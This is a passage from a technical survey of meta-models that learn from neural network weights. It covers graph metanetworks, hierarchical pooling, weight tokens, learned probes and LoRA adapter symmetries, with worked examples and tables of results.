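Zhou and colleagues proved that every linear layer that commutes with reordering has this form, provided that all neurons can be reordered, including the inputs and outputs. But an image classifier's inputs stand for particular colour channels or pixels and its outputs for particular classes, so reordering them changes the function. Navon and colleagues derived the corresponding layer for networks where only the hidden neurons can be reordered, which needs separate coefficients for each input and output. Zhou and colleagues offer both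 versions, and add labels to the input and output neurons in the one with fewer coefficients so that it can tell them apart. In either version, the number of coefficients does not depend on the width of the hidden layers. An unrestricted linear layer on the 4,970 weights of one of Unterthiner and colleagues' classifiers would have about 24.7 million coefficients.

A meta-model stacks several of these layers, with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. Each entry can hold several numbers instead of one, in which case the layer's coefficients become small matrices. To predict a single number, the meta-model averages the entries of each matrix produced by the last layer, which removes the remaining dependence on order, and passes the averages to an ordinary network.

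Restricting the layers in this way could prevent the meta-model from representing something useful. However, Navon and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks of any fixed layout, some setting of their meta-model's parameters approximates a network's output as closely as desired, given the network's weights and an input, both within bounded ranges. The meta-model can therefore in principle run the base network, although the proof does not show that training would find such a setting.

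For predicting accuracy, equivariant layers had a much smaller advantage over summary statistics than they had over raw weights in the image task. On the CIFAR-10 networks of Unterthiner and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues reached a τ of 0.934 with equivariant layers and 0.915 with summary statistics. On the house-number networks the scores were 0.931 and 0.843, so equivariant layers cut the share of pairs in the wrong order from 7.9% to 3.5%. Unterthiner and colleagues' own statistics model, which used boosted trees, had scored 0.93 and 0.85 on these two tasks. The gain on house numbers looks real, but the CIFAR-10 gain of 0.019 is only slightly larger than the gap of about 0.015 between the two teams' statistics models.

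A practical drawback of these layers is that their coefficients only work for networks with one particular number of layers, inputs and outputs. Navon and colleagues also found their meta-model hard to train on some tasks, and suspected it needed better starting weights.

### Networks as graphs

*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction to one layout. Kofinas and colleagues independently developed a similar method called "neural graphs", and both papers appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. A graph metanetwork turns each neuron into a node that stores its bias, and each weight into an edge that stores its value. It then runs a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates every node using its neighbours.

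Ma and colleagues write out a simple version. Let hᵢ be the list of numbers attached to node i, and eⱼᵢ the list attached to the edge from node j to node i. The starting values are hᵢ = ψᵥ(bᵢ) and eⱼᵢ = ψₑ(Wᵢⱼ). One round of message passing then computes:

- a forward message along each edge, mⱼ→ᵢ = ψₘ(eⱼᵢ, hⱼ);
- a backward message along each edge, from node k in the next layer to node i, mₖ→ᵢ = ψ₋(eᵢₖ, hₖ);
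- a new value for each node, hᵢ′ = ψₕ(hᵢ, Σⱼ mⱼ→ᵢ, Σₖ mₖ→ᵢ);
- a new value for each edge, eⱼᵢ′ = ψᵤ(eⱼᵢ, hⱼ, hᵢ).

After the last round, the readout adds up the nodes and makes the prediction:

g(θ) = ρ(Σᵢ ψᵣ(hᵢ)).

ρ and each ψ are small trained neural networks shared across the whole graph. The model sums the messages to each node, so their order makes no difference, and the readout is also a sum.

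The two-neuron network f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x) from earlier makes a graph whose four nodes are the input, hidden neurons A and B, and the output. To keep the arithmetic short, every node starts at 1, each message is the edge's weight times the sender's value, and a node's new value is the ReLU of the sum of its messages.

| Node | Forward messages | Backward messages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
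| Input | none | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 3 + 1 = 4 | none | 4 |

If the readout adds the nodes, the result is 8. Swapping A and B together with their connections swaps two rows of the table, so the result is still 8. Swapping only the outgoing weights changes the function but leaves every layer's summary statistics the same. A becomes 1 + 1 = 2 and B becomes −2 + 3 = 1, so the result is 7. One round of messages is therefore enough to distinguish two networks that the summary-statistics model cannot.

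By default, a graph neural network ignores any reordering of the nodes, even one that swaps neurons between layers, which can change what the network being read computes. Developers prevent this by giving all the interchangeable neurons in a layer the same label and using a different label for each layer. Each input and output gets its own label.

The same construction covers other kinds of layer. In Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' version, a convolutional layer has one node for each channel, and each edge carries the whole filter between two channels. A skip connection, which adds an earlier layer's output to a later one, becomes a set of one-to-one edges with the value 1. Since the functions ψ and ρ do not depend on the number of nodes, one graph metanetwork can accept networks of many widths and depths, though its predictions may be poor for sizes absent from its training data.

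### Scale symmetry and attention heads

Reordering the neurons in this example doesn't change the readout, but rescaling their weights can. Doubling A's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight preserves the function, but A's new value becomes 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the output's becomes 2.5, so the readout falls from 8 to 6.

A meta-model can avoid this by relying on quantities that rescaling doesn't change. For a ReLU neuron, one such quantity is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, which is 1 × 3 = 3 before the change and 2 × 1.5 = 3 after it. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) introduced ScaleGMN, which builds both scale and permutation symmetry into a graph metanetwork. The scale constraint has to match the base network's activation function. Batch normalisation, a common operation that brings each neuron's output to a standard spread, creates another scale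 symmetry. Han and colleagues point out that multiplying the weights in front of it by a positive constant doesn't change its output.

Transformers add another complication. Their attention layers compute a query, a key and a value for each element of the input, such as a patch of an image. The dot product of one element's query with another element's key determines how much of the second element's value goes into the first element's output. An attention layer usually has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel, and it adds up their results.

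In an attention layer, reordering the coordinates of the queries leaves the dot products unchanged only if the keys are reordered the same way. The coordinates of the values can be reordered separately, as long as the weights that follow them are reordered to match, and whole heads can be swapped. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, the first graph metanetworks treated attention weights like those of any linear layer, which captures these symmetries imperfectly.

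Their graph gives each head one node for every shared coordinate of its queries and keys. Each edge into that node carries both the query weight and the key weight, so reordering the nodes reorders queries and keys in the same way. The head's values have separate nodes, and edges with a constant value connect the two groups, so that exchanging heads moves both groups together. The construction covers only these reorderings, but attention has many more symmetries. For example, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose preserves every dot product.

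### The cost of a node for every neuron

A base network with L layers of d neurons has about L·d² edges, and a graph metanetwork has to update every edge in every round. With K rounds and w numbers per edge, memory during training grows with L·d²·K·w and computing time with L·d²·K·w². Doubling the width of the base network therefore roughly quadruples both.

Each vision transformer in the model zoo of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues has about 21 million weights, and its graph has 19,817,472 edges. Storing 52 numbers per edge at two bytes each takes about 2.1 GB, and training has to keep many such arrays in memory to compute gradients. One round of message passing took 51.8 GiB on a GPU with 64 GB, and a second round did not fit.

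After one round, each node has received information only from its immediate neighbours. The two most distant nodes in this graph are 27 steps apart, so a flat graph metanetwork, which works only at the level of neurons, would need far more rounds to relate the first layers to the last.

### Pooling neurons into heads, layers and blocks

In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues reduce this cost by running most of the computation on much smaller graphs. The meta-model starts with one round of messages between individual neurons. It then merges each layer's neurons into one node and each matrix's weights into one edge. To compute the features of a merged node or edge, it takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the original features and passes them through a small learned network. Further rounds of messages use the merged graph.

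Some architectures have natural steps in between. In a vision transformer, the neurons are merged first into heads and then into layers. In a ResNet-18, they are merged into layers and then into residual blocks, the groups of layers that a skip connection spans. With three levels, the meta-model is

g(θ) = R(F₃(Pool₂(F₂(Pool₁(F₁(G(θ))))))),

where G builds the graph, each F is one or more rounds of messages, each Pool merges nodes and edges, and R is the readout.

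| Graph | Vision transformer: nodes | Vision transformer: edges | ResNet-18: nodes | ResNet-18: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 46,951 | 19,817,472 | 10,125 | 1,405,184 |
| Heads | 208 | 363 | – | – |
| Layers | 88 | 123 | 43 | 50 |
| Residual blocks | – | – | 10 | 9 |

For the vision transformer, merging reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 160,000. Merging preserves permutation symmetry because the mean, maximum and standard deviation don't depend on order. Once each layer is a single node, the order of its neurons can't affect the later stages, so those stages need no special design. The attention heads stay interchangeable until the meta-model merges them too.

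The memory cost of a two-level version grows with

L·d²·(k₁ + 1)·w₁ + L·k₂·w₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of rounds on the neuron graph and the layer graph, and w₁ and w₂ the numbers attached to each edge. The width d appears only in the first term. For a base network with 12 layers of 384 neurons, another round on the neuron graph means updating about 1.8 million more edges, and another round on the layer graph about 12. In measurements on ResNet-18 networks, the flat version ran out of memory after three rounds, while the hierarchical version's memory use hardly changed up to 17.

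The remaining computational load comes from the single round on the neuron graph. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues reduced it by replacing message passing with a layer that updates each weight from the means of its row, its column and its whole matrix, much like the equivariant layers of 2023. This row–column version cut training memory by about 60%. Of the three designs tested on a transformer with 86 million weights, only this one fitted on one processor.

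### Accuracy and robustness on larger networks

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compared the designs on three zoos with a fixed architecture: their ResNet-18 networks, their vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and an existing collection of 15,689 transformer checkpoints with about 20,000 weights each, trained on handwritten digits. These are the values of τ for predicting accuracy:

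| Meta-model | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | ResNet-18, all data | Small transformers | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.804 |
| Hierarchical, two levels | 0.846 | 0.902 | 0.917 | 0.862 |
| Hierarchical, three levels | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| Row–column, two levels | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.940 |
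| Row–column, three levels | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.916 | 0.929 |

With all the ResNet-18 data, the hierarchy reduced the compute needed for predictions but didn't make them more accurate. It did improve accuracy when data were scarce. With a tenth of the training checkpoints, the three-level row–column version put 7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 13% for the flat version and 16% for summary statistics.

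On the vision transformers, the summary-statistics model ranked networks better than the flat graph metanetwork and slightly better than the two-level hierarchy with ordinary messages. The flat metanetwork could fit only one round of message passing, so it could hardly combine information from different layers, whereas the summary-statistics model passes the statistics for all layers to one regressor. All five pre-trained parents of these transformers have descendants in both the training and the test set, so high scores may partly reflect identifying a network's parent.

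Having fewer adjustable weights does not explain the flat version's poor result. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues shrank a three-level hierarchy to the same size, about 665,000 weights, and it still scored 0.936. A test on the small transformers supports the explanation based on reach. Their graphs have about a thousandth as many edges, so running a flat metanetwork for many rounds is practical. Its τ rose from 0.856 with two rounds to 0.916 with eight, about the same as the hierarchy's, and did not improve further with 16. Training with eight rounds took 8.1 hours, compared with 3.5 for the hierarchy.

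The team also predicted robustness, measured by how much a network errs on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, relative to a reference network. The values of τ were:

| Meta-model | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | ResNet-18, half | ResNet-18, all | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.808 | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
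| Hierarchical, three levels | 0.831 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.932 |
| Row–column, three levels | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.868 | 0.914 |

Summary statistics beat every graph-based design with a tenth of the data, but the designs performed almost equally well with all the ResNet-18 data. Robustness in this zoo seems to depend largely on features that layer statistics capture, possibly because the networks differ in learning rate and weight decay, which affect the overall size of the weights.

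### How much built-in symmetry is worth

For networks that store images, building a meta-model to ignore neuron order raised its accuracy on digits from near-failure to 93%. Training a fully connected meta-model on shuffled copies did not make up for lacking this symmetry. When the task is to predict a network's accuracy, the simplest competitor, summary statistics, already ignores neuron order. If a graph metanetwork does better, there must be another reason, such as the detail it keeps or the way it combines layers.

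A meta-model can nearly match a flat graph metanetwork on the ResNet-18 zoo without tracking which neurons each weight connects. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues removed all message passing between neurons from their three-level model, so that it merged each layer immediately, its scores hardly changed. It reached a τ of 0.851 with a tenth of the data and 0.898 with all of it, compared with the flat graph metanetwork's 0.900. The team credits the processing of the layer graph for the gain over summary statistics. Some of the gain may also come from the merging step, which learns what to compute from the weights, while the summary-statistics model uses seven fixed figures.

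Zhou and colleagues had found something similar on another task, in which a meta-model reads an untrained network and picks the 5% of weights to keep before training. CIFAR-10 networks trained with its choices reached 41.4% accuracy when the meta-model used the full equivariant layer, and 42.6% when it used a reduced layer that processed each weight separately. Random choices gave 21.1%.

SANE, a non-equivariant baseline that processes weights in pieces, scored only 0.633 on the full ResNet-18 zoo. This is weak evidence that built-in symmetry helps, because Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to a training set about a fifth the size of the one SANE's developers used.

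Networks for the same task can still differ after the effect of neuron order is removed. Navon and colleagues trained up to ten networks per clothing image, each from different random starting weights, and trained their equivariant meta-model on all of them. Its accuracy rose from 67.1% with one network per image to 75.1% with ten. If independently trained networks for an image differed only in the order of their neurons, the extra networks would not have improved its accuracy.

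Merging each layer immediately therefore makes sense for ranking ordinary trained networks by accuracy. But like summary statistics, it misses some changes to the function. In the two-neuron example, swapping only the outgoing weights changes the function but not the merged layers. If someone may have rearranged the weights deliberately, or if the label depends on particular connections, keeping one round at the level of neurons is worth the extra computation.

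## Reading large networks in pieces: weight tokens, probes and adapters

Flat graph metanetworks already strain a GPU's memory on networks with about 20 million weights, and many language models have billions. Meta-models for large networks therefore process the weights a piece at a time, use only the base network's responses to a few chosen inputs, or read only a small adapter added to a large model.

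### Cutting the weights into tokens

Language models split text into short units called tokens. Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024) did the same with weights in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*. Their meta-model, SANE, generated the ResNets mentioned earlier in connection with the variety of model zoos. It is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the input into a short code and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from that code. Training it requires no labels, because the target is the input itself.

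Preparing a network for SANE takes four steps:

1. Standardise the weights of each layer across the zoo.
2. Align the hidden neurons with those of one reference network.
3. Arrange each layer as a matrix with one row per output channel, and cut every row into tokens of d numbers, filling the last token with zeros if necessary. A layer with c rows of m weights gives c·⌈m/d⌉ tokens.
4. Attach to each token its place in the network, its layer and its place within the layer.

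A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 filters has 64 rows of 576 weights, one per output channel. With d = 288, each row becomes two tokens, so the layer becomes 128 tokens. A whole ResNet-18 becomes about 50,000 tokens.

During training, SANE sees only a window of consecutive tokens, around 1% of a ResNet-18 at a time. Memory use depends on the length of the window and not on the size of the network. The loss has two parts,

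L = (1 − γ)·L_rec + γ·L_con.

L_rec is the squared error between the original and rebuilt tokens, excluding padding. L_con compares the codes of two versions of the same window, one from the aligned network and one with its neurons reordered. It is lower when the two codes are similar to each other and different from the codes of other networks, so SANE learns from examples to ignore neuron order.

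To describe a whole network, the encoder works through all its tokens in chunks, with some neighbouring tokens on each side for context. The average of the N resulting codes, z̄ = (1/N) Σₙ zₙ, represents the network, and a linear regression maps z̄ to a property such as accuracy. Only the regression needs labelled networks. These are the R² values for accuracy, with linear regressions on each input:

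| Zoo | Raw weights | Layer statistics | SANE code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, MNIST | 0.965 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Small networks, SVHN | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Small networks, CIFAR-10 | −7.580 | 0.965 | 0.885 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | – | 0.802 | 0.795 |

For predicting accuracy, SANE offers no clear advantage over layer statistics, which take much less computation. Unlike layer statistics, though, SANE's codes can be decoded back into a network. Schürholt and colleagues sampled new codes near those of trained ResNet-18s and decoded them into networks that reached 68.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no further training of the weights.

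Tokens lose much of the information about how a network is connected. An early and a late layer of a ResNet-18 never appear in the same training window, and averaging the codes blurs any information the encoder extracted about particular neurons. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues object that token methods ignore a network's graph structure and symmetries, and so need more training data. The objection about symmetries is overstated for the original SANE, which aligns its networks and trains on reordered copies, but it applies fully to some of SANE's successors.

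### From small zoos to public repositories

SANE grew out of the 2021 paper *Hyper-Representations*, in which Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth flattened each network's weights into one long list and trained an autoencoder to turn the list into a code. The codes predicted accuracy, training settings and the generalisation gap better than earlier methods. But each autoencoder accepted lists of only one length, which tied it to one architecture, and long lists took too many computing resources to process.

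In 2022 the group began to generate networks from the codes, but the autoencoder reconstructed layers with small weights poorly because the squared error depends mostly on layers with large weights. A single badly reconstructed layer can reduce a network's accuracy to chance. Normalising each layer across the zoo solved the problem, but it required every network to have the same layers.

Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, removed that requirement. They trained one autoencoder on 2,000 vision networks from Hugging Face, totalling 171 billion weights. Before computing the error, they rescaled the original and rebuilt tokens by the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, instead of normalising by layer. They also cut each layer as one continuous list instead of row by row, which reduced padding from 20% of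 a token to 0.01%. They did not account for neuron order, because they could not tell which reorderings preserve the function of an undocumented architecture.

The switch to public networks made predictions worse. Falk and colleagues compared the new codes with those of an autoencoder trained only on CIFAR-100 networks, using three ResNet-18 zoos. With the new codes, R² for predicting accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.69 on the CIFAR-10 zoo, from 0.96 to 0.92 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.96 to 0.90 on Tiny-ImageNet.

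The team used the autoencoder to generate starting weights for 25 architectures, then trained each network for five epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The average accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 40.4% from ordinary random starts and 30.7% with an autoencoder trained on a single CIFAR-10 zoo. However, for the 60.5% result, the autoencoder received one existing network of each architecture as an example to sample around, so part of the gain over random starts probably comes from that network.

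Two systems build on this work. *GeoSANE* (2026) trains a similar autoencoder on networks for geospatial data. *WeightCLIP* (2026) trains SANE alongside an encoder for image datasets, so that a sample of images can serve as the prompt for generating a network.

### Running the network on learned inputs

Another way to avoid the weights is to run the base network and look at what comes out. In this literature a "probe" is an input fed to the network, not a classifier of activations as described earlier. The meta-model has k probes, p₁ to p_k, and a small classifier C that takes the base network's responses to all of them:

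ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(p_k)).

Training adjusts both C and the probes, which are the same for every base network. It backpropagates the error on ŷ through C and then through the base network, whose weights stay fixed, to the numbers in each probe.

Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* that probes learned in this way were no better than random ones. On networks that each store one clothing image, 128 learned probes identified the item with 80.8% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for 128 random probes. The learned probes seemed to overfit to the training networks.

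Their remedy, ProbeGen, computes each probe as pᵢ = G(zᵢ), where zᵢ is a learned list of 32 numbers and G is a generator that all the probes share. G is a stack of linear layers with no activation functions between them. A single linear layer could represent any function that the stack can, but gradient descent on a stack tends to find simpler solutions. For image classifiers the layers are convolutional, which gives the probes some of the local structure of images.

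The table below includes the graph metanetwork of Kofinas and colleagues, called neural graphs, with and without probe responses as extra input. The first two columns give accuracy at classifying the image stored in a network's weights. The other columns give Kendall's τ for ranking small CIFAR-10 classifiers from two model zoos, one by Unterthiner and colleagues and one called Wild Park.

| Meta-model | Digits | Clothing | Unterthiner zoo | Wild Park |
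|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural graphs | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural graphs with 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 directly learned probes | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

The image task suits probing unusually well because 128 probes of a network that stores an image read off 128 points of the picture, which turns the task into ordinary image recognition. The rankings are stronger evidence that probing works. On Wild Park, ProbeGen put 3.4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 9.2% for neural graphs without probes.

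ProbeGen also needed far less computation than neural graphs with the same number of probes. For a batch of 64 networks from the Unterthiner zoo, ProbeGen took 3.4 billion operations and neural graphs took 94.6 billion. For the digit networks, the figures were 0.02 billion and 63.4 billion. The saving helps less with very large base networks, because training backpropagates through several of them in every batch. Kahana and colleagues concede that this takes resources equivalent to training such a network.

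Much of ProbeGen's success at ranking networks seems to come from measuring their confidence. Accurate networks gave sharper class probabilities on the probes, and a classifier that saw only the entropy of each response (how spread out the probabilities are) still reached a τ of 0.877 on Wild Park. ProbeGen could probably overestimate the accuracy of an inaccurate but overconfident network.

### Whether probing counts as reading weights

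Kahana and colleagues compare weight-reading methods to static program analysis, which examines code without running it, and probing to dynamic analysis, which runs the code and observes its behavior. ProbeGen learns both which inputs to give a network and how to interpret the responses. Once trained, it needs only the responses, so it works on a network whose weights are secret but which can be queried through an online interface. By a strict definition, it therefore isn't a meta-model that reads weights.

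Probing avoids the symmetry problem, because two networks that compute the same function give the same responses. But it loses evidence that exists only in the weights. A probe that starts at x = 2 would miss the dormant neuron from the earlier example, which switches on only above x = 100. Training will not move the probe towards the neuron either, because the gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero.

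ProbeGen also requires the outputs to mean the same thing in every base network, so it doesn't work on a repository of classifiers with different classes. Because it uses only each network's inputs and outputs, it cannot generate edits to individual weights.

### Probing a single layer

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, probe one hidden layer instead of the whole network. Their meta-model, ProbeX, multiplies the layer's weight matrix X by learned vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, then combines the results:

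zₗ = Xᵀuₗ, e = Σₗ Mₗ·ReLU(Vᵀzₗ), y = T·e.

All probes share the matrix V, which shortens each response. Each probe also has its own small matrix Mₗ, and T turns the sum into a prediction. No image or text passes through the base network.

ProbeX reads a layer's weight matrix X. Horwitz and colleagues prove that without the ReLU, ProbeX is equivalent to a linear classifier on all the entries of X, with the classifier's coefficients in compressed form. An uncompressed linear classifier for one layer of their larger networks can need over a billion coefficients, while ProbeX has about 2.5 million and trains in under ten minutes on a small GPU.

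Since the learned vectors multiply fixed positions in X, reordering the neurons would change the prediction. ProbeX works because it compares only networks fine-tuned from the same parent, in which a given position tends to keep its meaning. To test how much this matters, the team trained 500 small ResNets from one parent, which had itself trained for only one epoch, and 500 from separate random starts. They then trained a linear classifier to predict which 25 of 50 image classes each network had learned. It was right 84.4% of the time for the networks with a shared parent and 50.2%, no better than guessing, for the others. Adding networks from three other parents to the classifier's training set lowered its accuracy on the first family to 72.4%.

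For a harder version of the task, they fine-tuned 4,000 larger networks from four parents, each on a random half of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Guessing would again score 50%.

| Parent | Summary statistics | Linear classifier on one layer | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| Vision transformer, DINO pre-training | 51.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, MAE pre-training | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
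| Vision transformer, supervised pre-training | 52.2% | 66.3% | 88.5% |

Summary statistics predict accuracy well but contain almost no information about which classes a transformer has learned. Neural graphs did no better than chance on the transformers, even when adapted to a single layer.

ProbeX can also match weights to words. The team fine-tuned 5,000 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on a few pictures of one kind of object, and trained ProbeX to map each copy's weights to the text embedding of its object's name. For 30 kinds of object absent from that training, ProbeX picked the right name 89.8% of the time. In a sparser collection with 150 unseen kinds, it was right 50.5% of the time, compared with under 1% for guessing. In preliminary tests on the image classifiers, the same approach did not extend to unseen classes.

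ProbeX uses only one layer, unless someone trains a version that combines several, and each new parent requires a new ProbeX. The second restriction may be tolerable, because 20 families accounted for half of the about 250,000 Hugging Face networks with a recorded parent.

### Why adapters need their own meta-models

The Stable Diffusion networks in that experiment were LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter keeps a weight matrix W of the large model unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together, B and A have 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix BA has 16,777,216, so a meta-model that reads B and A directly has 1/256 as many numbers to process.

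The difficulty is that many pairs of thin matrices give the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA,

so replacing B by BR and A by R⁻¹A changes the stored numbers but not the model. A tiny example, with r = 2 and matrices written by rows:

| | B | A | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 2), (3, 4) | (1, 2), (3, 4) |
| With R = (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (−2, −2), (3, 4) | (1, 2), (3, 4) |

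Reordering neurons gives a finite number of equivalent networks, whereas R can vary continuously and has 64 free entries for a rank-8 adapter. The order of the large model's own neurons is no longer a problem, however, because all adapters for one model share it.

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, compared five ways of dealing with this symmetry. Each ends in an ordinary fully connected network, but the input differs:

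- **Raw factors:** the entries of B and A, with no allowance for R.
- **Aligned factors:** B and A after the rotation that brings them closest to a template adapter. This removes the effect of rotations and reflections but not of other choices of R.
- **Singular values:** r numbers that give the strength of the update BA in its main directions. They don't depend on R, but replacing B by −B reverses the update and leaves them unchanged.
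- **Full product:** all the entries of BA, which gives up the saving in size.
- **GL-net:** the product (ΦB)(AΨ), where Φ and Ψ are learned matrices that shrink the long side of each factor to about 32.

In GL-net, R cancels, since (ΦBR)(R⁻¹AΨ) = ΦBAΨ. The result for each adapted matrix has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries and can be computed without forming the full product BA. GL-net can include more layers, with a special activation function that respects the symmetry, but Putterman and colleagues found that one linear layer was often enough. With one layer, it closely resembles ProbeX, which also multiplies the update by learned vectors on both sides, and Horwitz and colleagues remark that the method can be viewed as probing.

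### What adapters reveal

The team trained 3,900 Stable Diffusion adapters on pictures of individual celebrities, another 2,046 on subsets of ten image classes, and 2,000 adapters for the language model Qwen2 1.5B on subsets of the science quiz ARC. For the Stable Diffusion adapters, the meta-models had to predict how well generated images match their prompts (τ), attributes of the celebrity's face, and which image classes were in the training data and how many there were. For the Qwen2 adapters, they had to predict which of 19 sources the quiz questions came from and the language model's accuracy on the quiz (R²).

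| Input | Image match | Face | Classes | Number of classes | Sources | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 0.226 | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% | 0.107 |
| Aligned factors | 0.654 | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 55.0% | 0.965 |
| Singular values | 0.667 | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% | 0.983 |
| Full product | 0.677 | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 0.695 | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 0.987 |

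Meta-models that ignored the symmetry did very badly on almost every task. For those that account for it, the best input depends on the task. The singular values, which measure the strength of the update, are nearly sufficient for predicting quiz accuracy. These adapters had randomly chosen training settings, which may explain much of the variation in strength. Singular values were also by far the best input for counting the classes, though they are poor for identifying them. GL-net counted about as well as one would expect if it guessed which classes were present and then added them up.

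The weak results for quiz sources suggest that even if we can tell from an adapter's weights whose face it draws, we may not be able to tell which texts a language model has seen.

The compute GL-net needs grows slowly with the size of the underlying model. In timing tests with rank-4 adapters on one attention matrix per layer, it took at most seconds per adapter even at the dimensions of a 175-billion-weight model, where using the full product of the adapter's factors ran out of memory. *W2T* (2026) instead converts every adapter to one standard factorisation, so that any ordinary architecture can process it.

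Tokens also work for adapters. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a SANE-style autoencoder on about 5,700 rank-1 adapters, each of which makes an image generator draw one synthetic face. Each adapter becomes 312 tokens of 320 numbers, and the code keeps 256 numbers per token, so the compression is slight. Changing a single attribute, such as baldness, worked equally well on the codes and on the raw weights. With random noise added, the raw weights soon produced only texture, while the codes still produced faces, though distorted ones. The autoencoder can also hold adapters of ranks 1 and 2 in one set of codes, which a method with a fixed-length input cannot. They split the data by adapter, not by face, and the full collection has a median of six adapters per face, so some of the autoencoder's apparent quality may come from near-duplicates on both sides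 of the split.

A meta-model that reads only the adapter misses information in the base model's weights, W. The same update BA can have different effects on two large models, and an adapter that doesn't affect a fault already present in W contains no sign of that fault. Within each of these experiments, all the adapters modified the same base model, and Putterman and colleagues leave meta-models that work across several base models to future research.

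## Gradients as input, and detecting wrong answers

Weights fix a network's behaviour on every input at once. A gradient concerns particular examples and records how the network would have to change to fit them better. Take the two-neuron network f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x) again, with its weights (1, −2, 3, 1), and suppose the correct output is 5 at both x = 2 and x = −1. With squared error as the loss, the gradients are:

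| Input | Output | Correct output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | (12, 0, 4, 0) |
| −1 | 2 | 5 | (0, 6, 0, −12) |

Training moves each weight against its gradient. At x = 2 the output is too high, so both of the first neuron's weights would shrink. At x = −1 the output is too low, and only the second neuron is active, so its outgoing weight would grow and its incoming weight would become more negative.

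A meta-model given the weights and an example could in principle work out the gradient itself, but it would first have to learn to imitate backpropagation. Supplying the gradient removes that need, but someone has to choose the examples, and the loss requires a target output. Needing a target is awkward when the aim is to find out whether an answer is right.

### A layer's gradient as two short lists

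For a single example, most of a gradient's entries are redundant. A linear layer takes a list of inputs a and computes

uₘ = Σₙ Wₘₙ·aₙ + bₘ.

Let gₘ = ∂L/∂uₘ be the rate at which the loss L changes with the layer's m-th output. Backpropagation computes these numbers on its way through the network. The weight Wₘₙ affects the loss only through uₘ, and uₘ changes by aₙ for each unit of change in Wₘₙ. By the chain rule,

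∂L/∂Wₘₙ = gₘ·aₙ,

or, for the whole matrix, ∇W = g·aᵀ. This is the outer product of the two lists, a matrix of rank one. The gradient for the biases is g itself. With a = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), for example, the gradient matrix has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2).

Gelberg and colleagues store gradients as two numbers for each neuron, its activation and its error signal. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but its activations a and error signals g total only 2,000 numbers. Ordinary training already computes both, so collecting them takes almost no extra work.

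The saving applies per example, because an average over 128 examples is a sum of 128 such products and no longer splits into two lists. In a transformer, each token of a text contributes its own product, so a text of 500 tokens needs 500 pairs of lists. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix, those pairs hold as many numbers as the full gradient.

### What the average gradient loses

Training algorithms usually average the gradients of a batch. The average gives a direction for changing the weights but little information about curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Curvature matters because a step that is safe where curvature is low can overshoot where it is high.

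A model with a single weight, f(x) = θx, is enough to show the loss of information. With the loss ½(θx − y)², an example's gradient is x(θx − y) and its curvature is x². Suppose that each batch has two examples, and that the model's output is 1 too high on one and 1 too low on the other:

| Inputs in the batch | Gradients | Average gradient | Mean squared gradient | Curvature |
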